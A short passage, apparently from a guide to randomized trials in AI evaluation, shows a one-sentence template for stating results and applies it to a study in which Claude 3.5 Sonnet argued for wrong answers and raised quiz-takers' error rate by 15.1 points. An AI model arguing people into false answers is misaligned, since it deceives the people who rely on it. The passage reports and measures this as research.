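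*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a one-sentence template for stating the result that includes the people, the task, the AI, the effect and the comparison group. For Liu and colleagues' quiz, it might read: "Among Americans answering two-choice questions online in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the error rate by 15.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 10 to 20) when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with people who answered alone."
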